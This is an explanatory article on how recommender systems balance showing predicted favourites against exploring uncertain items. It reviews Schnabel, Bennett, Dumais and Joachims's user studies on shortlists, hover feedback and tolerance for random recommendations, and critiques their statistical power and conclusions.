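# Tobias Schnabel and Thorsten Joachims on how much algorithmic exploration users tolerate

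## Why a recommender must show people things they may not like

A recommender system is software that uses records of a person's interests to pick items for them, such as films, songs or news stories. Streaming services, online shops and news sites rely on these systems, which learn mostly from users' reactions to the items they are shown. A system that shows only what it already predicts a person will like therefore gathers little evidence about what else that person might like. To gather more, it must sometimes show items the person may not like.

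Tobias Schnabel and Thorsten Joachims, working with Paul Bennett and Susan Dumais of Microsoft Research, measured how showing people items they may not like affects them. Schnabel wrote his doctorate under Joachims at Cornell University and is now a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, according to his staff profile there, *Tobias Schnabel*. Joachims, a professor at Cornell, said in SIGKDD Explorations' *An Interview with Dr. Thorsten Joachims* that he has long been interested in systems that learn from human behaviour and also give people information they can use.

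### Learning from what people do

Explicit feedback is an assessment the user gives deliberately, such as a star rating or a thumbs up. Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour that the system treats as evidence of interest, such as clicks, hovers and time spent on a description. *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* (Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims, 2018) describes how a recommender typically uses implicit feedback. The interface displays some items and records what the user does with them. The learning algorithm treats the clicked items as positive examples and predicts which other items the user would click, usually drawing on other users' records too. Those predictions determine what the interface displays next, and the cycle repeats.

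System builders like implicit feedback because it is plentiful and users provide it without extra effort, but it is indirect. A user may click on a film more because of a striking poster than out of real interest. A missing click is even harder to interpret, since the user may have disliked the film or never noticed it.

A harder problem is that the gaps in the records are far from random. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Recommendations as Treatments* that people mostly watch and rate films they like, while systems mostly show items they predict people will like. To see how much this matters, the team took a complete set of film ratings, revealed about 5% of them with the same skew as real data, and used that sample to grade several artificial sets of predictions.

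One of these sets was perfect except that it turned a batch of one-star ratings into fives, so half of the films it rated as favourites were ones the users hated. Its true average error was 0.102 stars, but its error estimated from the visible ratings was 0.011, because one-star ratings were rarely sampled. Another set made the same number of mistakes, but on four-star films, which is a much milder fault. Its true error was 0.026 and its estimated error was 0.173. Anyone comparing the two on the visible ratings would therefore have chosen the worse one.

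Statistics can correct much of this. Schnabel, Swaminathan and their co-authors weighted each observed rating by the inverse of its chance of being observed, so that a rating with a one-in-twenty chance counts twenty times. On average, the corrected estimates matched the true errors. But the method works only if every pairing of user and film has some chance, however small, of being observed, because weighting can't recover ratings that are never observed.

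### Exploitation and the loop it creates

Exploitation means showing the items that the system already predicts the user will like. If a system does nothing else, users who never search or browse on their own have no chance of seeing the items it rates poorly. The system can then correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. If it overrates romances for some user, it shows romances, the user ignores them, and the estimate falls. If it underrates documentaries, it shows none and gets no clicks that would raise the estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that a purely "greedy" algorithm, one that always takes the best-looking option, can fail because it never retries good options that look bad at the start.

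Retraining a recommender on its own output can further narrow what it shows. *When Relevance Meets Novelty* (2025) describes existing recommenders as closed loops whose training data come mainly from past interactions, which limits the search for new interests. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites earlier findings that repeated feedback and retraining can make popular items more popular and what users see more alike.

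Users often experience this loop as a filter bubble, a selection of information that follows their earlier clicks and searches and leaves out most other things. The researchers' own account, Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, compares it to having a personal chef who always offers the same five favourite dishes. The meals are reliably good, but the diner never finds out about other dishes. How narrow a real person's selection becomes depends a good deal on how much they find by other routes.

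The solution is to show users some items whose appeal is uncertain and learn from their responses. Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, call this algorithmic exploration, following the usage in machine learning. It improves coverage, which is how much of the catalogue, or of a user's possible interests, the system has evidence about. It also benefits other users. A newly released film has no clicks until somebody sees it in a list, and *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) mentions new releases as a case where one person's response improves other people's recommendations.

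A recommender learns more by showing items it is uncertain about, but the user is also less likely to like them. Exploration cost is what the user loses in relevance, satisfaction or effort because the system shows some items in order to learn.

### An invented example with five slots

In a made-up example, a film service has shown one viewer many thrillers, and she clicks on half of them. It has never shown her a documentary. Records of similar viewers suggest a one-in-five chance that she loves documentaries and would click on 70% of those she sees. Otherwise, she would click on only 5%. The first documentary it shows her therefore has an 18% chance of a click, compared with 50% for a thriller.

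| What fills the five slots | Expected clicks today | What the service learns about her taste for documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Five thrillers | 2.50 | Nothing |
| Four thrillers and one documentary | 2.18 | A click raises the chance that she loves them from 20% to 78%; no click lowers it to 7% |
| Five documentaries | 0.90 | Nearly everything: the number of clicks would identify her type correctly about 98 times in 100 |

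Five thrillers is the best panel today and will still look best tomorrow, because nothing will have changed the service's estimate. If she does love documentaries, the service will keep getting 2.5 clicks per visit instead of 3.5, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Showing the viewer one documentary instead of a thriller loses 0.32 expected clicks. Most of the time she ignores it, and the service goes back to thrillers with a slightly better estimate of her tastes. If she clicks, the estimated chance that she will click on the next documentary rises to 56%, above the thrillers, so the service has reason to switch. Averaged over both outcomes, the option to switch is worth about 0.05 clicks on each later visit, enough to make up for the initial loss after seven visits, or sooner if the service keeps learning after the switch. The experiment is therefore worthwhile for a viewer who will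 return fifty times. It is a pure loss if she never comes back, though the service may still learn something useful for other people.

Five documentaries settle the matter almost at once, at a cost of 1.6 clicks on a single evening.

### The simplest rule for exploring

A service has thousands of such unknowns and cannot work out each one by hand. The simplest general rule is the ε-greedy strategy, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) calls a popular heuristic. The designer sets a small probability, ε (epsilon). The system chooses an option at random with that probability, and otherwise chooses the option with the best average result so far. The standard model behind the rule is the multi-armed bandit, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines, and sees the payoff only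 of the one it chose.

Suppose the film service applies the rule to each slot separately with ε at 10%. Then 59% of panels contain no random film, 33% contain exactly one, and 8% contain two or more. Leaving the random films unmarked among the ordinary recommendations is known in the literature on these studies as mix-in exploration.

Random choice guarantees that every film is eventually shown, but it is slow. With 2,000 films, a single user would have to see some 4,000 panels for each film to come up at random once on average. Real systems shorten this by generalising, so that one click on a documentary counts as evidence about other documentaries and about similar viewers. The ε-greedy schedule also ignores the rewards observed so far, which Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls a big flaw. As a result, the algorithm keeps sampling options that have already done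 badly. Better methods concentrate on options that might still be the best.

### How theorists count the cost

To compare such methods, theorists use a quantity called regret. Let M be the average reward of the best option, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the average rewards of the options that the algorithm chooses in rounds 1, 2 and onwards. Regret after T rounds is the total shortfall:

R(T) = (M − m₁) + (M − m₂) + … + (M − m_T)

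A greedy algorithm stuck on a second-best option loses the same amount on average in every round. So does ε-greedy with a fixed ε, because it never stops experimenting. The usual remedy is to shrink ε, the share of rounds spent exploring. In one schedule that Slivkins analyses, ε falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds, to about one in ten after a thousand rounds and one in a hundred after a million (ignoring constants and slower-changing factors). Total regret, the sum of these losses, still grows, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

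Regret in this form concerns one choice at a time, while a recommender fills a whole panel. A common way to extend it is to add up the values of the items. *Efficient Learning in Large-Scale Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2014), for instance, defines the return from a set of items as the sum of their individual weights. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) spell out the assumption behind this approach in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*. In their version, the value of a panel is a sum of one term per slot. Each term may depend on the user, the item and the position, but not on the other items in the panel, which they note rules out interactions between items.

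That restriction is worth accepting for a practical reason. A catalogue of 2,000 films yields about 32 million billion ordered panels of five, far too many to try. If the values of the films in a panel add up, a system needs only 10,000 numbers for each kind of user, one for every film in every slot.

Adding up the clicks lost to exploration, though, gives the same total whether the exploration happens all at once or is spread out. In the invented example, the total loss is 1.6 clicks whether the viewer is shown five documentaries on one evening or one on each of five evenings.

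Viewers probably judge a panel of recommendations as a whole rather than item by item. Someone who sees four promising thrillers and one odd documentary can pick a thriller, but someone who sees five odd documentaries may decide the panel is useless and stop looking at it, even on later evenings when it holds five excellent thrillers. Adding up the effects of separate items would leave out this loss of trust. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) describes people as judging whole systems in this way. They find a system useless when its recommendations are too narrow, and impersonal or ineffective when too many are poor matches.

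Theorists have models for panels whose items interact. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) notes that the presence of some items can change how users respond to others, so the panel's value depends on how users choose among its items. *Algorithms for slate bandits with non-separable reward functions* (2020) covers rewards that cannot be split by slot, so picking the best item for each slot separately may not give the best panel. These models can allow for a user who loses patience, but researchers have to observe people to learn how many bad items that takes.

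Such observations are scarce. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei wrote in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) that the negative effects of exploration on user behaviour were still largely unmeasured. Meanwhile, designers have to guess. Schnabel and his co-authors write in their Microsoft article that practitioners who fear losing customers often favour short-term satisfaction and neglect exploration.

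The studies therefore examine how a person's experience changes as exploratory items take up more of a panel. Each added item might do about as much harm as the one before. If people can overlook a stray item but not a bad panel, the first one or two should do little harm and later ones much more. A single jarring film could also spoil an otherwise good list, with further ones adding little harm. A designer would spread exploration thinly across many panels in the second case and concentrate it in a few in the third.

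Exploration is worthwhile only if people respond to the exploratory items, and a user who has given up on the panel produces no clicks for the system to learn from. Any test therefore has to record behaviour as well as opinions, in a setting where people produce plenty of behavioural data as they choose. Schnabel and his colleagues had already built such a setting around the shortlist, a temporary, always visible list of the items a user is considering.

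## The shortlist study of 2016 and its sequel on easier feedback

People choosing from a long list often improvise a memory aid. They open a browser tab for each candidate or put items in a shopping cart to keep track of them. In *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2016) built such an aid into the interface. Unlike a wish list or a queue, their shortlist serves a single decision, such as what to watch tonight.

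The team expected shortlists to help both users and the recommender. Short-term memory holds only three to nine items, by the estimates they cite, and loses an unused one in about 18 seconds, so a list on the screen should make choosing easier. The list should also give the recommender more feedback. Few people use optional rating buttons (fewer than 1% in one case the team cites), but users who shortlist a film for their own benefit also reveal an interest in it.

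### Choosing a film for a friend

Sixty people, most of them graduate students in science and engineering, came to a laboratory and picked a film to watch with an imagined visitor, a good friend they hadn't seen for a year. Each person did this eight times, four with a shortlist and four without, and half started with the shortlist. Each choice was from a new set of 1,030 films, so nobody could learn the catalogue.

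The screen showed eight films at a time, sorted by year with the newest first, then by rating with the best first. Users could page through the list, filter it by year, genre or review score, and click on a film for a plot summary and other details. In the shortlist version they could also drag films into a list that stayed in view, or add them with a button, but nobody told them to use the list.

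| Average per session | With shortlist | Without shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the chosen film (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.15 |
| Seconds taken to choose | 173.6 | 117.4 |
| Different films displayed | 133.0 | 89.5 |
| Films displayed after the chosen one first appeared | 90.8 | 39.7 |
| Films whose details the user opened | 3.94 | 2.75 |
| Films with any feedback | 5.71 | 2.75 |

At the end, 52 of the 60 participants preferred the interface with the shortlist. Participants had used the shortlist in 224 of the 240 sessions that offered it, and in 215 of those they made their final choice from it. When comparing the two interfaces, 47 said the one with the shortlist had left them more satisfied with their choices, and 3 said the plain one had. But the ratings participants gave straight after each choice differed by only 0.14 points between the interfaces on a five-point scale.

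The paper concludes that people make better decisions with a shortlist, which goes further than the evidence. The team measured how satisfied people felt with their choices, and nobody watched any of the films. Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested a related aid, a table that set selected products side by side in a simulated shop. They assessed the quality of the purchase decisions and found improvements on some of their indicators. Decision quality is harder to test for films, because only the viewer can judge the choice, and only after watching.

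### From the first good film to a list of candidates

After each block of four choices, users reported how they had chosen. With the shortlist, 43 of the 60 said they had collected several good candidates and then picked one, while 3 had taken the first film that seemed good. Without it, 18 had collected candidates and 23 had taken the first good film. Psychologists call taking the first acceptable option satisficing. Many of these users satisficed with one interface but not the other, although psychologists often treat satisficing as a trait that some people have and others lack.

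Most of that contrast comes from the second half of the experiment. In the first half, when nobody had yet seen the other interface, 19 of 30 people with a shortlist collected candidates, against 15 of 30 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second half, 24 of the 30 who had just gained the shortlist collected candidates, against 3 of the 30 who had just lost it. Losing the list seems to have discouraged people from keeping track of candidates at all, though tiredness may have played a part, since everyone chose faster in the second half.

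The behavioural evidence doesn't depend on this. In the first half alone, people with a shortlist took 212 seconds per choice and saw 155 films, compared with 144 seconds and 102 films for people without one. With either interface, the film the user chose had appeared within the first 5% of the films displayed in more than half of sessions. Shortlist users kept browsing much longer after that point, presumably because they could no longer lose a good candidate by looking further. Users without the list were twice as likely to stop as soon as they came across the film they chose.

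Schnabel and colleagues call this browsing exploration too, but the users did it themselves. No algorithm was choosing uncertain films for them.

### Why a longer session need not be a worse one

Users took 56 seconds longer per choice with the shortlist, but they seem to have spent that time looking at more films, not struggling with the interface. On average, they viewed a new film about every 1.3 seconds with or without the shortlist. They could have stopped at any time and chosen a candidate they had already found, yet most preferred the shortlist interface even though they spent longer using it.

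Time alone could not have settled this. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, which Dumais also worked on, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) studied long sessions on the Bing search engine. A long session with many queries can come from someone who enjoys learning about a topic or from someone who can't find what they need. Telling the two apart takes finer clues, such as a run of closely related queries in quick succession, which suggests impatience.

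More options can make things worse. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) describes an experiment in which lists of twenty recommended films took more effort than lists of five, which made choosing harder and left people less satisfied. However, *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which people took longer and looked further when films came in several themed rows instead of one grid, and found the selection more varied and novel.

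One plausible reason for the different outcomes is that shortlist users extended their own search and could end it when they liked, whereas the system set the length in the experiment with lists of five and twenty. Algorithmic exploration is closer to the longer list because it shows people films they did not ask for. A separate test is therefore needed to tell whether its users would be in the same good mood as the shortlist users.

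### Does the extra feedback improve recommendations?

With the shortlist, users opened the details of 43% more films. (The paper says about 30% because it divides the difference by the larger figure.) They also put 3.48 films per session on the list and added about half of these without opening the details, probably because they already knew the film. A system that recorded only clicks on details would have missed that interest. When both kinds of action are counted, the shortlist yielded feedback on slightly more than twice as many films.

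Neither interface contained a recommender, so the team tested the value of this feedback afterwards, on the recorded sessions:

1. From one session, they took the chosen film and 99 others drawn at random from the same 1,030, and set these 100 aside.
2. Among the remaining films that the user had seen, they treated every film that the user had clicked or shortlisted as preferable to every film that had merely appeared on the screen.
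3. They trained a ranking model on those preferences. The model had each film's year, popularity, actors, directors and plot summary to work with, and learned which of these features went with the user's interest.
4. The model then ranked the 100 films it had not trained on, and the team noted where the chosen film came.

The team trained each model on only one session, much as a service would with a new customer. They scored 180 sessions for each interface this way and used the other 60 to tune the method.

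The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average across sessions of one divided by the position of the chosen film. If that film comes first in one session, fourth in another and twentieth in a third, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3, or 0.43. Shuffling the 100 films at random gives 0.052 on average.

Models trained on shortlist sessions scored 0.119, and models trained on sessions without a shortlist scored 0.063. Schnabel and colleagues describe this as a nearly twofold improvement, and the difference is too large to put down to luck. But the lower score is barely above chance. Random shuffling would score 0.063 or more over 180 sessions about one time in ten. The models learned something from the shortlist feedback but may have learned almost nothing from ordinary clicks, so the ratio between the two scores is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be for a recommender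 that already worked.

Mean reciprocal rank also gives great weight to first place. Moving the chosen film from near the bottom of the ranking to the top in about ten of the 180 sessions would be enough to produce the whole gap between the two scores. The gain may have been more evenly spread, but we can't tell from the average.

The comparison omits a more obvious baseline, which is to keep the films in the list's original order, from newest to oldest. This would probably have beaten both models, because most of the chosen films appeared very early in the list. The advantage would have been unfair, since people can only choose what they see and they saw those films first. The test still shows that shortlist data carry information about taste, but it doesn't establish whether the models were any good.

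Scores from ranking against a small random sample can be inconsistent with scores on the full catalogue. Krichene and Rendle pointed this out in 2020 and advised avoiding such scores where possible, which started a lively dispute among researchers, according to *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022). Here, first place among 100 films means only something like a place in the top ten of 1,030.

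The team also tried ranking shortlisted films above films that the user had only clicked, but the score was 0.116, practically the same as before. They took this as a reason for designers to encourage more interaction and worry less about distinguishing between types of it, though they acknowledged that a handful of examples per session may be too few for the distinction to help.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply outside the laboratory. The participants were science students making eight choices in a row for an imaginary evening, unlike typical film viewers. In a working service, the feedback would also change the list while the user was still looking at it, which did not happen here.

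### Making it easier to look

The shortlist gained its feedback partly by keeping people at the screen longer. In a second study, the researchers made smaller changes to how a screen presents films. The final version appeared at the 2019 WSDM conference on web search and data mining as *Shaping Feedback Data in Recommender Systems with Interventions Based on Information Foraging Theory* (Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims, 2019). The figures below come from a February 2018 draft.

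Information foraging theory, which Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card proposed in the 1990s, borrows from biologists' accounts of how animals look for food. People looking for information follow promising cues and move on when a place no longer seems worth the effort. Information scent is a person's estimate, based on a cue, of how valuable further information would be and how hard it would be to get. On a film site, the cues are the poster and caption. Information access cost is the time and effort needed to reach the details.

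Schnabel and colleagues varied both scent and access cost in a Netflix-like interface, where users could page through a row of posters. The strong-scent version showed each film's title, year, genre and star rating with its poster, while the weak-scent version showed only the poster. With low access cost, the details appeared when the cursor rested on a film, and with high access cost, the user had to click an information button. The team recruited 578 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person chose two films to watch "now", from separate sets of 1,155. The two interfaces each person used differed in either scent or access cost, but not both.

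Afterwards, users rated some of the films from 1 to 7 on how much they wanted to see them. Films they had hovered over for less than half a second were rated about as low as films that had never appeared on the screen. Films they had hovered over for one to two seconds got ratings around 4, the middle of the scale. Films with longer hovers were rated clearly higher, about as high as films that users had clicked for details. The team therefore counted clicks and hovers of at least two seconds as positive feedback.

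| Information on display | Positive events, click for details | Positive events, hover for details | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster only | 3.34 | 4.93 | 48% |
| Poster with title, year, genre and rating | 3.59 | 4.89 | 36% |

The draft reports these two rises as 32% and 27%, again dividing by the larger number. Unlike the shortlist, the hover interface did not keep people longer. The team also found no difference in the number of films people browsed, so the extra feedback came from the same amount of browsing.

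A two-second hover does not mean quite the same thing in both versions, because in one the user is reading the details and in the other the cursor may just be resting on a poster. If the easier interface had produced many idle hovers, those films should have earned lower ratings, but average ratings for each type of event did not differ significantly between the interfaces. This does not prove that the ratings were equal. The team also trained no model on the extra events, so any improvement in recommendations is only inferred from having more data of similar quality.

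Most people preferred the hover version, and it scored as less demanding on every part of a standard workload questionnaire except time pressure. Those who preferred clicking often said it let them concentrate on one film at a time. People also preferred having more information on display, and 35% mentioned the star rating as a reason. With hovering, though, the bare posters gave the system slightly more feedback, drawing 4.27 positive events against 3.72 for the fuller captions. That difference was not statistically significant, but the increase in all hovers over half a second was, probably because people had to hover to see details that the captions would have given them.

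These favourable opinions come from the 444 of 578 participants who remained after the team dropped those who had rushed, stopped for more than 90 seconds or reloaded the page. The team also dropped anyone who rated their own final choice at 3 or lower. That rule removes people who clicked carelessly to collect their $1.80, but also people who tried and ended up with a film they didn't want. If one interface had led to more such failures, the rule would have hidden some of them. It also guarantees that the chosen films have high ratings. This is less of a problem for the counts of hovers and clicks than for the claim that the changes left users' experience intact.

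Later eye-tracking work partly supports treating long hovers as a sign of interest. De Leon-Martinez and colleagues recorded the gaze and cursor movements of 87 people choosing films from rows of posters, where hovering over a poster opened details. In *Through Their Eyes*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) analysed 575 of these sessions that ended in a click. In more than 90% of them, the clicked film ranked first or second among the 15 on screen for gaze and cursor time. This is partly because users have to move the cursor to a film before they can click it. But *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) also reports that cursor and gaze moved together for nearly every user reading a chatbot's answers.

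Clicks seem less straightforward. In the same film data, users credited the poster for more than half of their selections. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) tested a common assumption from web search, that once someone has looked at an item, only its appeal determines whether they click. The assumption failed for these rows of films, where the chance that users clicked a film they had looked at also varied with its position. The more popular films were further left, so the effects of position and appeal are hard to separate completely. Even so, a recommender that tries out an unfamiliar film in a poor position could easily treat the effect of that position as dislike of the film.

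## The 2018 study of how much exploration people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett, Dumais and Joachims presented a test of the downsides of exploration for users at the WSDM conference in February 2018. They asked more than 600 people to find a film they would like to watch on a made-up streaming service. The interface again had a shortlist, and this time it also had a recommender, which filled a panel with five films based on what the person had shortlisted so far.

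Participants arrived without any viewing history, so the system used their shortlists to personalize the panel, which took only a few additions. The team then tested mix-in exploration by replacing ordinary recommendations in the panel's five slots with exploratory films. The first of six conditions had no exploratory films, and each later condition had one more, until they filled all five slots in the sixth. Kihwan Kim, who builds on the study in the later paper *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*, notes that the exploration was hidden from users.

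The team picked the exploratory films at random. They knew of cleverer methods, but they write in their Microsoft article that they wanted to find the worst harm exploration could do. A system could do more harm by picking films that a person is sure to hate, but one designed to learn would rarely do worse than random choice. The harm also depends on the catalogue, since many random picks will be tolerable if it holds mostly well-known films.

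After choosing a film, participants answered questions about the system, including how relevant, helpful and transparent its recommendations were, where "transparent" means that the user can understand why the system made them. The team also recorded clicks, hovers and additions to the shortlist, and examined the quantity and quality of this feedback. Schnabel and colleagues define quality, in their related work on hovering and clicking, as how well an action reflects a preference for the item.

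### Little change at first, then a sharp fall

Participants reported no significant loss of relevance, helpfulness or transparency when the panel held one or two exploratory films, but they found the recommendations significantly worse on all three when it held many. Interaction changed minimally when a few slots held random films and decreased sharply when more did. The team's Microsoft article describes "a fairly sharp threshold" beyond which exploration becomes intolerable.

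It is less clear where the threshold lies, so a cautious designer would stop at two slots. The article treats one or two slots as safe and "a large number" as harmful. According to the team, people tolerate some poor items as long as most of the panel is relevant, which would make three random films out of five too many. Kim, summarising the study three years later, places the harm at more than 60% of the list, which taken literally means four or five slots.

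Kim also reports that novelty rose with the number of exploratory films, and that people were about equally satisfied with the film they finally chose, whatever the panel contained. The second result is less surprising given that people could also browse the catalogue. They presumably found their first films that way, since the panel needed a shortlist to work from, and they could go back to browsing if the panel was no use. The random films damaged people's opinion of the recommender more than their choice of film. On a service whose home page consists entirely of recommendations, people would have fewer other ways to find a film.

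Transparency is probably lost because random films don't depend on the user's shortlist. Adding a thriller to the shortlist has no sensible effect on the panel when all five films are random, but it still affects the other three when only two are random.

Some of the fall in interaction was inevitable, because a random film attracts fewer clicks than a well-chosen one. But if this were the only cause, each swap would lose about the same number of clicks, and the total would fall in a straight line. Interaction instead changed little at first and then dropped steeply, which suggests that people also changed how they used the panel. They may have given more attention to the good films when only one or two others seemed out of place, then stopped looking once hardly any suited them.

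### Why too much exploration defeats its purpose

The amount of feedback that a service gets on exploratory films from each panel is the number of exploratory slots multiplied by the average number of interactions per exploratory slot:

feedback = slots × interactions per slot

The designer sets the first factor, but the second depends on whether people are still looking at the panel. This table uses invented interaction rates to show how one factor can fall as the other rises.

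| Exploratory slots | Chance of an interaction with each exploratory film | Interactions with exploratory films per 100 panels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6 |
| 2 | 6% | 12 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 13.5 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 5 | 1% | 5 |

In this example, a panel of five random films yields less feedback than a panel with only one random film. A third random film adds only 1.5 interactions per 100 panels, and it replaces a good recommendation.

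An extra slot increases feedback only if the interaction rate per film doesn't fall too far. When the number of slots goes from two to three, the rate must stay above two-thirds of its previous level. From three to four it must stay above three-quarters, and from four to five above four-fifths. The requirement therefore gets stricter as slots are added, while people are also losing patience.

A neglected panel can also distort a learning algorithm's estimates. If the algorithm treats every ignored film as disliked, it will lower its estimates for all five films even when the person has stopped looking at the panel.

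### How many panels it takes to cover a catalogue

Two slots per panel add up across users. Suppose a service has 1,000 films and wants to show each of them 100 times on average. That takes 100,000 showings, or 50,000 panels with two random films each. If 5,000 people a day see one panel each, this would take ten days. At the invented interaction rate of 6%, each film would then have about six interactions.

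Filling all five slots with random films would give the same 100 showings per film in only 20,000 panels, or four days. But at an interaction rate of 1%, each film would get about one interaction. Reaching six interactions per film would take 120,000 panels, or 24 days, more than twice as long as with two slots, and everyone would see useless panels in the meantime.

Two random slots also give each of the 1,000 films at least a one in 500 chance of appearing in each panel, as the 2016 correction for skewed data requires.

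Learning about one person takes much longer than covering the catalogue. A viewer who visits a hundred times sees at most 200 of the 1,000 films in the random slots. At a 6% rate, she interacts with about twelve of them, so the service still has to generalise.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no cost"

The study's practical advice depends on its finding that one or two random films had no significant effect. By convention, a result is significant if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when there is no real difference. A non-significant result can therefore mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one.

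If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, calculates that a simple comparison of two groups of 100 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. With a difference of that size, a random person from the better condition would give a higher rating than a random person from the other about 61% of the time.

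On a five-point scale, this could easily be 0.3 points, since answers to similar questions in Kim's later experiment had standard deviations of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. A difference of 0.3 points is about twice the difference in satisfaction the team had found between choosing with and without a shortlist. A designer might well care about a loss of 0.2 points, and a study of this size would usually miss it.

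The study's real sensitivity may have been lower, because online studies often lose participants to quality checks. If it lost the same proportion of its 600 participants as the team's study of hovering and clicking did, about 77 people would remain in each group, and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power would rise to 0.45 standard deviations. Correcting for comparisons of several conditions with the baseline would raise it further.

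The same problem affects the threshold. Suppose that every random film does exactly the same harm, lowering ratings by 0.1 standard deviations, so that there is no threshold at all. Two groups of 100 would give these chances of a significant result:

| Exploratory slots | Invented true loss (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 56% |
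| 4 | 0.4 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 94% |

About two times in three, researchers would find no significant effect at either one or two slots. They would probably find clear effects at four and five, so a linear decline would look like a threshold. A test for a trend across all six groups would detect the decline about 99 times in 100, but it would not show whether the decline was linear.

To show that the curve bends, researchers have to compare the sizes of the drops, for example the loss between zero and two slots with the loss between two and four. Schnabel and colleagues describe the response as non-linear, but "no significant effect" at one or two slots is weak evidence that the curve is flat there.

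It is better evidence against the idea that a single jarring film spoils an otherwise good list. If the first random film had caused a drop of half a standard deviation, a comparison of two groups of 100 would have detected it about 94% of the time.

Showing that a harmful effect is negligible takes many more people. Researchers first have to decide what difference is too small to matter, then show that the true difference is within that limit. For a limit of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, Brysbaert gives a figure of 430 people per group, which would mean about 2,600 for six conditions. Treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect is a common mistake. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology* estimates that about 81% of psychology articles that discussed such a result may have made it.

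An average can also hide a few people who mind exploration a great deal. If two random films lowered the ratings of one person in ten by one standard deviation and left everyone else unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.1 standard deviations, and a study comparing groups of 100 would detect the change about one time in nine. Ayiku and colleagues found signs of such differences in existing records of film ratings and music listening. The point at which more exploration stopped helping varied between users, and it tended to come earlier for those with short histories, who are often new customers about whom a service has the most to learn.

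### One session, and nobody watched the film

The participants used an unfamiliar service once, so they had no earlier experience to make them trust or distrust the panel, and no later visits on which to avoid it. Two odd films may be easy to overlook on the first evening, but a single session can't show whether regular users would eventually find them irritating, learn to skip them, or come to enjoy the occasional surprise.

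People can also tolerate bad film suggestions fairly easily, because a poster and a caption let them reject one in a second or two. An unwanted song on a music service takes up more of the listener's time, and an unsuitable job advertisement or news story may annoy people in a different way.

Participants judged the films without watching them. Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, with 40 people for songs and another 40 for short films. Among those who rated the recommendations twice, average ratings for songs rose by 0.59 points on a five-point scale after listening. The increase was largest for people who had first rated the recommendations lowest, although very low ratings tend to rise when people rate again anyway.

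Average ratings of the short films barely changed after viewing. But when these participants could choose again after seeing all three films, 62% chose a different one. Some may have switched because they thought they would have to watch their choice again. Still, this suggests that people can judge a set of films reasonably well from descriptions and be much less sure which one they will enjoy. The 2018 study may therefore have measured the annoyance of random films better than their benefits, since someone who would have loved an unlikely film had no chance to find out.

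The study's largest gap concerns long-term satisfaction, which is the reason for exploring at all. Schnabel and colleagues took a sensible first step by looking at the feedback a system could learn from. But they never measured whether people became more satisfied later, which requires following users over time. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes live tests in which removing part of the pool of discoverable items reduced the number of satisfied daily users, and the loss grew as the test went on. Benefits that build up this slowly would not appear in a study of one evening.

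### Would better-chosen films cost less?

A good reply to some of these doubts is that the team deliberately used a crude method. If people can tolerate two random films out of five, they should find two carefully chosen ones easier still. In their Microsoft article, the team mention exploring only with popular films as one option they wanted to study next.

Showing popular films would probably annoy fewer people, but the service would learn less because it already has plenty of feedback on them. It would learn more about the individual viewer than about neglected parts of the catalogue. Well-chosen films may also take more effort to reject, because people can dismiss an obviously unsuitable film at a glance but may read the whole description of a plausible one.

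Later experiments on working services partly support the reply. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of adding unfamiliar categories to the short-video feed of Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. Adding random items raised the number of new categories users encountered by 0.12% and lowered video views by 0.17%, but neither change was significant. Adding items that the ranking model had scored highly but never shown raised that number by 3.47%, with no sign of a loss in views.

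However, Fan and colleagues chose those better items because the model predicted with high confidence that users would like them, so the items were not exploratory in quite the same sense. Choosing items this way is good for offering people variety, but it does little to correct the model's underestimates.

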